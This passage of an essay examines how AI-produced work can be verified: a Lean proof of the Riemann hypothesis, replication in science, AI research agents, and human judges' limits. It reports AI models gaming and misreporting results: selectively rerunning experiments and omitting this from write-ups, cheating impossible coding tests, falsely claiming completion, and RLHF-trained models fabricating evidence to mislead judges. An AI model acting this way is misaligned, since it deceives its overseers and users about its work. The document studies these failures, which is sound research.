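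**The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined long before anyone had a proof to fit to it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The Lean version matches Riemann's claim that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6, … has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined and Mathlib assigns it a value by convention.

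*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the proof without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people did the same.

**The code proves that statement.** A library this large could redefine the zeta function somewhere and then prove an easy theorem under a famous name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the statement exactly. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

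The proof is valid. Volunteers exported it to a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes and checked it with several kernels. A data file can't run code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere with the check. This precaution mattered because Sutherland had compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the text-handling bug.

| Kernel | Main reason to trust it | Result on the Riemann proof |
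|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Years of use and recent repairs | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Independently written, in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Verification under way | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | Consistency proof | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
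| con-ron | Proved to follow con-leche's algorithm, in Rust | Accepted the exported proof |

At first, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it.

Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the theorems. This step is essential because a user can add any statement to Lean as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean records an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on `sorry`, the word that marks an unfinished step. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick an object from any type that has one. The third makes two groups of objects equal if their members count as equivalent.

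On the day of the release, before these checks had finished, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining bugs to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened here. Several AI results had already needed retracting, but none of them had a Lean certificate.

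The best evidence against a hidden exploit came five days later, when Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorem statements are unchanged and that six kernels, counting two variants of the official one, accepted the new version. An argument that depended on a kernel bug would have had to survive the rewrite and still be wrongly accepted by all six kernels.

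Other AI-written proofs may be less secure. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass the standard comparison tool despite a flaw that takes experts at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Verified kernels make a Lean bug less likely but don't prevent errors in the statement, so the flawed proof seems more likely to involve a theorem that needs thousands of lines of new definitions.

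### A proof that nobody can follow

The kernels established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians do not yet know why. On the day of the release, Terence Tao ranked this proof last among three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that a first look suggested the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other fields.

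Alpöge published no explanatory paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said he was joking when he put the length of a written version at 250,000 pages, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to read.

The code is also hard to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the original files contained any comments. Volunteers who tried to trim the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of it, and their trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Sernau's team released a second rewrite for human readers, with documentation and about 300,000 lines of code.

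Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has started a prose account with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page working draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the draft fully proves. The Lean code proves the theorem, but a reader of the draft still can't follow the argument from beginning to end.

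Many mathematicians think this leaves the most important work undone. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) opens with William Thurston's line that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", and gives an example from his own career. One of his best theorems was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other people later used those definitions in a 700-page book. A proof checker could have certified the theorem, but that would not have shown whether the definitions were valuable.

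In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and build on. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a problem is solved only when mathematicians have both. On that view, Alpöge has answered Riemann's question but has not yet solved the problem.

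An opaque answer may even do harm. In early September, Tao (2026) described how an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Part of the reason may be that mathematicians have traditionally earned credit for proving things first. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes similar credit for "motivated explanations", which would reward someone for making sense of a theorem that a machine had already proved.

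Understanding a result without being certain of it also causes problems. De Toffoli and Duede recall that Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, and that critics thought this had created a roadblock for others in the field. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a newer example from the day Alpöge released his code, a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems that they had found with the help of AI models.

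Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture exhausted its referees, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". People who only use a theorem can benefit from that reliability without understanding the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later refined the test so that, if the hypothesis holds, a 100-digit number that passes about 106,000 short calculations is certain to be prime. Miller's test now has an unconditional guarantee, as other tests already did, and a programmer can rely on it without opening any of the 175,187 files.

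## Scientific claims with weak experimental tests

Nobody can prove that a drug slows a disease the way one can prove that a test for primes works for every number. Researchers have to give the drug to patients, who get better or worse for many other reasons too. The claim is that the drug works, the artefact is a set of measurements with a statistical analysis, and the verdict is usually a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the drug did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result positive, or statistically significant, when p is below 0.05. Anyone who uses this threshold agrees to accept about one in 20 useless drugs, whereas a sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs.

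### What a positive result is worth

The threshold, or *significance level*, is a false acceptance rate. The *power* of an experiment is the chance that it gives a positive result when the effect is real. The acceptance formula therefore applies to experiments, with power in place of s and the significance level in place of f. If one hypothesis in ten is true, about 64% of positive results are true at 80% power, but only about 31% at 20% power, because fewer true hypotheses pass while the number of false ones that pass stays the same.

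A study's power depends on the size of its sample and of the effect. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80% power takes about 64 people in each group. Detecting half that difference with the same power takes four times as many people. With only a dozen people in each group, the power to detect the original difference is about 20%. Researchers run the study because they don't know how large the effect is, so they can only guess at the study's power.

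Weak studies also overestimate the effects they detect. In a study of 206 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be statistically significant, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant positive correlation found in a study of that size is too high.

Negative results from studies with low statistical power provide little evidence against a hypothesis. If a hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true, a negative result at 80% power lowers that chance to about 17%, while a negative result at 20% power lowers it only to 46%.

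### When a prediction fails

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The discrepancy was six times the estimated error, so chance was very unlikely to explain it. Relativity rules out such a result, and most physicists suspected the equipment rather than the theory. Within months the team found the fault, a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system.

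The predicted arrival time depended on relativity and on assumptions about the distance, the clocks and the cables, so the failed prediction showed only that at least one of these was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. It is a form of *underdetermination*, in which the same evidence fits more than one explanation. By contrast, a failed proof check in Lean points to a particular step.

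A failed prediction is weaker evidence against a hypothesis when researchers are less sure of the other assumptions behind the test. Suppose a biologist gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and the predicted effect will appear only if the hypothesis is true and the experiment works as intended. If the biologist is 95% sure the experiment works, a failed prediction lowers the hypothesis's probability to about 5%. If the biologist is only 60% sure, the probability falls to about 29%.

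Blaming the equipment was reasonable in 2011 because relativity had passed a century of tests and the team could inspect the cable. But blaming the experiment can protect any theory. Someone who believes in a useless drug can always suggest that the dose was too low or the patients too ill. Such an excuse deserves attention if it leads to a further test that could show it is wrong.

Repeating an experiment runs into the same difficulty. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone who repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. If the new study finds no effect, the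 original researchers can reasonably object to the choice.

### Many analyses of one dataset

Before computing a p-value, analysts have to decide which participants to exclude, how to measure the outcome and which other variables to adjust for. Suppose they try five independent analyses and report the one with the lowest p-value. If there is no effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, only about a third of positive results are true, even if the analysts never miss a real effect. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the false positive rate is lower than 23%, but readers can't calculate it without knowing what the analysts tried.

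The best measurements of this come from SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of social science funded by the American defence agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, making their own analytical choices. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow range of the original result, though 74% reached the same broad conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Analysts who wanted a particular result could have chosen among these results.

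Even repeating the original calculation often fails. SCORE's researchers could get the data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, and matched 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. The rate of at least approximate matches was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

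Those papers date from 2009 to 2018, and many journals have tightened their rules since. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a check of 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Most of the problems arose in the steps between the two, where authors clean the data, drop participants and construct variables. Analysts also have the most freedom in these steps.

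### What replications found

A *replication* tests the same claim with new evidence. For SCORE, Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The replications were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original paper reported.

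The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, and for 49.3% of the papers after weighting for papers with several claims. In another 9.7% of papers, the effect was significant in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Some failed replications may have missed real effects, so more than half of the original claims could be true. The median replication had 545 participants, which by a rough calculation gives only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. A 49% success rate would be consistent with about three-quarters of the claims being true if all the real effects were that small, and with about half if they were as large as first reported. The true share is probably in between, because the 0.10 median includes false claims with no effect, so the real effects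 are typically larger than 0.10.

The original studies appear weaker by the same calculation. Their median sample of 206 was ample for detecting a correlation of 0.25 but gave only about 30% power to detect one of 0.10.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest criterion required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. The most lenient pooled the old and new data, so the original positive result counted towards its own confirmation. López-Nicolás's *Evaluation of replication success* (2026) tested these criteria on simulated data and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. When the reanalysis combined each pair using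 methods that correct for bias in the original study, it rejected "no effect" for 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method.

A successful replication can also be misleading. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, they may agree on a result that is an artefact of the questionnaire. Tyner and colleagues conclude that single replications matter less than the evidence that builds up over many studies. This is sensible advice for a science that can wait decades, but someone who has to accept or reject a claim this month still has no way to verify it.

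### Outcomes that arrive late, or only once

When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, researchers often measure something quicker. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with those heartbeats died more often. The drugs did make irregular heartbeats less frequent. A large American trial called CAST then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. The heartbeat measurements had been accurate, but fewer irregular beats did not mean fewer deaths. A system that searched for drugs using only those measurements would have ranked these two highly.

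Some events happen only once. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If nothing happens, the odds in favour of the first analyst rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It would take more than 30 comparable cases without a disaster to favour that analyst by 20 to 1, and there may never be that many. If the disaster does happen, the evidence favours the second analyst by 10 to 1, but it comes too late to be useful.

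Researchers can sometimes find other data to test the same claim. Tyner and colleagues did this for 66 of SCORE's 164 papers, using existing data that the original study had not used. The success rate was 51.4%, close to the 47.8% for newly collected data. This approach helps with recurring events such as elections and recessions, but not with an event that has no close precedent.

### From an AI proposal to the laboratory

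Materials science seems to offer a firmer test, since a laboratory can try to make a substance that a computer has proposed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The A-Lab tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Language models trained on the chemical literature proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another algorithm revised the recipes that failed. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

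The robots certainly made something, and to identify it, the system fired X-rays at each sample. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so software compared the measured pattern with the one expected from the predicted structure. The evidence that a sample was a new compound was the fit between these two patterns.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials. The predictions put each metal in its own fixed position in the crystal, but in real samples two metals often share positions at random, as in an alloy. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns that differ mainly in some weak peaks. The software checked for a match with the predicted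 structure but didn't rule out the known disordered version.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a fair defence of the laboratory, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the paper's title. The dispute was fairly easy to resolve because the X-ray data were available and other chemists knew which alternatives to look for, but specialists still took months to review what the machines had produced in 17 days.

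Testing is slower in medicine. The company Insilico used AI to pick a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. That took about 18 months. About four years later, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial to look for a benefit in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.

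The trial mainly tested safety, and its groups were small. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 in the treated group, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 in the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The result is promising enough to justify a larger trial. AI shortened the search for a candidate drug, but testing the drug takes as long as before because it depends on how quickly patients' lungs deteriorate.

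### AI systems as machine-learning researchers

Checking AI-produced research in machine learning has taken a lot of expert work, even though the field should be one of the easiest experimental sciences to check. Its experiments run on computers and often finish within hours, and other people can run the same code.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. After the researchers corrected for this and excluded gains due to chance, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's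 method gave no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, the models reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which reliably produces an apparent improvement by luck alone. Both models recognised the problem in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused, but either way a human had to check every result.

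The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because it measured them against a published success and left out the human projects that tried to improve training and failed. But newer models that had probably seen the technique in their training data also failed to match it fully, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a more open-ended task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the two papers,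 and so knew the questions well, reviewed the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned those ideas after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

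The agents also had AI reviewers. The main one didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer's verdicts don't establish its accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

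Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias probably did not decide the outcome, since the papers also broke the conference's length limit and their own AI reviewer also judged that they fell short. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Blind peer review would have avoided the bias, but it is noisy, since a second NeurIPS committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts.

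Models do much better when each experiment produces a reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI coder ran it. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same AI coder but no AI help in planning. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

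The benchmark's multiplier compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though with only eight problems the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results, regardless of computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months. Forecasts based on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on which measure the forecaster uses.

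Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. This probably explains much of the contrast with the rejected papers, although the models differed too. An agent in *TasteVal* learned within hours whether its last idea had worked, while the agents that wrote the NeurIPS papers had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

### What a stronger test costs

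In *preregistration*, researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data, so they can't choose whichever analysis passes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other practices changed over the same period, but a fall that steep suggests many earlier successes depended on choices researchers made after seeing the results. A similar rule for Epoch AI's test, such as reporting the average of a fixed number of runs, would have removed the gain from selecting good scores.

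A plan costs little money to write, but it makes following up an unexpected result harder. Researchers can still explore the data, as long as they label what they find as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh data. Someone also has to compare the finished paper with the plan. Brodeur and colleagues had their teams record each article's deviations from its plan.

*Holdout data* are data that the generator never sees. In *TasteVal*, the model saw its score on one set of data while it worked, but its final result came from a hidden set. An automated auditor then looked for rule-breaking, and people confirmed each case it flagged. The most common violation was training on the data meant only for checking progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) likewise used a held-out benchmark to check training methods that AI agents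 had devised to make models safer.

A holdout becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 100 useless models each guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will typically score about 54%, and someone who sees only that score may mistake it for a small improvement. Keeping the data secret prevents this, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the test. Jaffe and Sherburn have not released their tasks, so readers have to trust their account of them.

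Independent replication adds the most evidence. In the earlier example with 80% power, a positive result has a 64% chance of being true, and a second, independent success raises that to about 97%. Replication also takes the most work of the remedies. SCORE as a whole involved 865 researchers and ran from 2019 to 2026. The programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers, started replications for 198 of them, and finished 164.

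Since nobody can replicate every claim, SCORE also tested whether forecasts could identify the ones that would replicate. Groups of people using two methods predicted the outcome correctly 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current models. An accuracy of 76% is too low for accepting a claim, but it can help a funder decide which claims to replicate first.

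## Answers that human judges cannot assess

When no program or experiment can settle a question in time, a person has to read the answer and judge whether it is correct. People fail at this for several reasons, and more money would fix only some of them.

### Five obstacles

Someone who does not read Hungarian cannot tell a good Hungarian translation from a bad one, but can hire a translator to judge it. Paying for expertise helps much less with work at the edge of knowledge. Hardly anyone can judge Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, and learning to do so takes years.

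Other judges know enough to assess an answer but don't have enough time. An hour is plenty to read a 4,000-word story and answer a question about it, but in three minutes a good reader will get through perhaps a fifth of the story.

Sometimes only the AI system has the relevant facts. Suppose a system predicts what Alice will say next. To predict well, it may have built a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Its developers can check the predictions against what she says, but they can't check its answer to "Is Alice happy with this arrangement?" in the same way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such facts *inaccessible information*. Roughly, information is accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a system trained on things they can check would report it anyway. More time doesn't help a judge who has no evidence to examine, and money helps only if it buys a new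 way to get evidence, such as a forensic team that can find out whether someone has broken into a computer.

Consequences can also come too late to help someone judge an answer before acting on it. If a forester recommends one variety of oak over another, it will take about 80 years to find out whether that was right, but the landowner has to plant this winter. The landowner can buy records of older plantations but can't make the new trees grow faster.

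Finally, there may be no agreed standard for a good answer. Two judges of a literary prize can read the same novels carefully and still disagree about which is best, and more time may only sharpen the disagreement. A larger jury gives a more stable verdict, but that verdict still reflects the jury's taste.

### Fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. Nobody can write down the criteria for tasks towards the fuzzy end. This alone need not make an answer hard to judge, since anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one.

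When a task has no clear criteria for success, checking an answer becomes difficult if human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and *fuzzy task* here has that narrower meaning. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a situation that nobody has tested.

Systematic mistakes matter more than random ones, which cancel out across many judges. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges will lower that figure further. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Most physicists polled in 1880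 would have said that it existed.

### How training on approval moves the errors

Developers often train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People or a reward model score the model's answers, and over many rounds the training algorithm shifts the model toward the features of high-scoring answers and away from those of low-scoring ones.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers before training. Eighty contain obvious mistakes, and judges accept 20% of these. The other 20 contain hidden mistakes, and judges accept 80% of those. Training discourages obvious mistakes because they score badly. The model learns to give the right answer when it can find it, but when it can't, a mistake that judges don't notice scores best. Say that after training, 20 of the 80 answers with obvious mistakes have become right, 40 now contain hidden mistakes, and 20 still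 contain obvious ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 80 | 20 |
| Hidden mistakes | 20 | 60 |
| All wrong answers | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that judges reject | 68 | 28 |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 32 | 52 |

The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but the false acceptance rate has risen from 32% to 65%, so more wrong answers now get through. The judges find fewer than half as many mistakes as they used to, and may conclude that they can relax. The same pressure acts on automatic checks, but an engineer can at least rewrite a test suite once someone finds the gap.

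The problem gets worse when the question concerns inaccessible information. A system asked about Alice's feelings could learn to report what it has inferred about her thoughts, or to give the answer its trainers would find most believable. Both approaches score equally well where the trainers can check the answer, but the second scores better where the truth looks slightly wrong to them.

AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers miss because people seldom make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system doing research that writes a test for whether another model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test may detect from the file name that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human errors might check the statistics but not the file name.

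### The first measurement with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this shift directly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after RLHF on tasks whose right answers they knew, and had people judge both versions without knowing which was which.

The reading task used passages of nearly 4,000 words. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit, so only the shortage of time made the answers hard for the freelancers to judge.

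For the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write tests and run the program. Their answers were checked against a suite averaging 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and once with one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite.

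| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted: before → after | All judging errors: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models were trained, the share of answers that the judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first reading experiment, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

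The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges got worse, depending on the experiment, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least secure because, with only ten students, it just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

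Training also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet its error was easier to spot.

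Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A failed replication

The experiment has since drawn serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the work and found faults in its code. During training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

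They then gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, replaced the outdated Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

They repeated only the reading experiment with general preferences, without the human study. They note that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

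*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real judges don't have time to check long documents either. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but the first is weak, because a developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the text it was being asked about would fix the problem.

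The original measurements still show that people accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that it would be so large. The faults also created the conditions under which the effect should be strongest. A model given a tenth of the story can seldom learn to answer correctly, and a reward model given none of it can't reward correct answers, so the only thing left to improve is how convincing the answers sound. Restoring the missing text solves this problem in a reading test, but nobody has the missing text when the information is inaccessible.

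When Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 in their replication but brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling, so they no longer counted the outcome as reward hacking. It is unclear whether the arguments in this test had become more persuasive, because no human judges saw them.

### Other evidence from newer models

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports supporting evidence from an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). However, the experiment counted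 misleading language, which may not deceive readers.

Recent models still fake success when they can't achieve it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. The testers can easily catch this behavior because they know the tasks are impossible, but a customer who doesn't know that would have a harder time.

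### Two committees, one pile of papers

The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were freelancers and students working under time pressure. Experts who have weeks do better, but not by a very reassuring margin, according to the best evidence.

In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference secretly sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, which is the source of Leike's figure of 77% agreement. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

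The two committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

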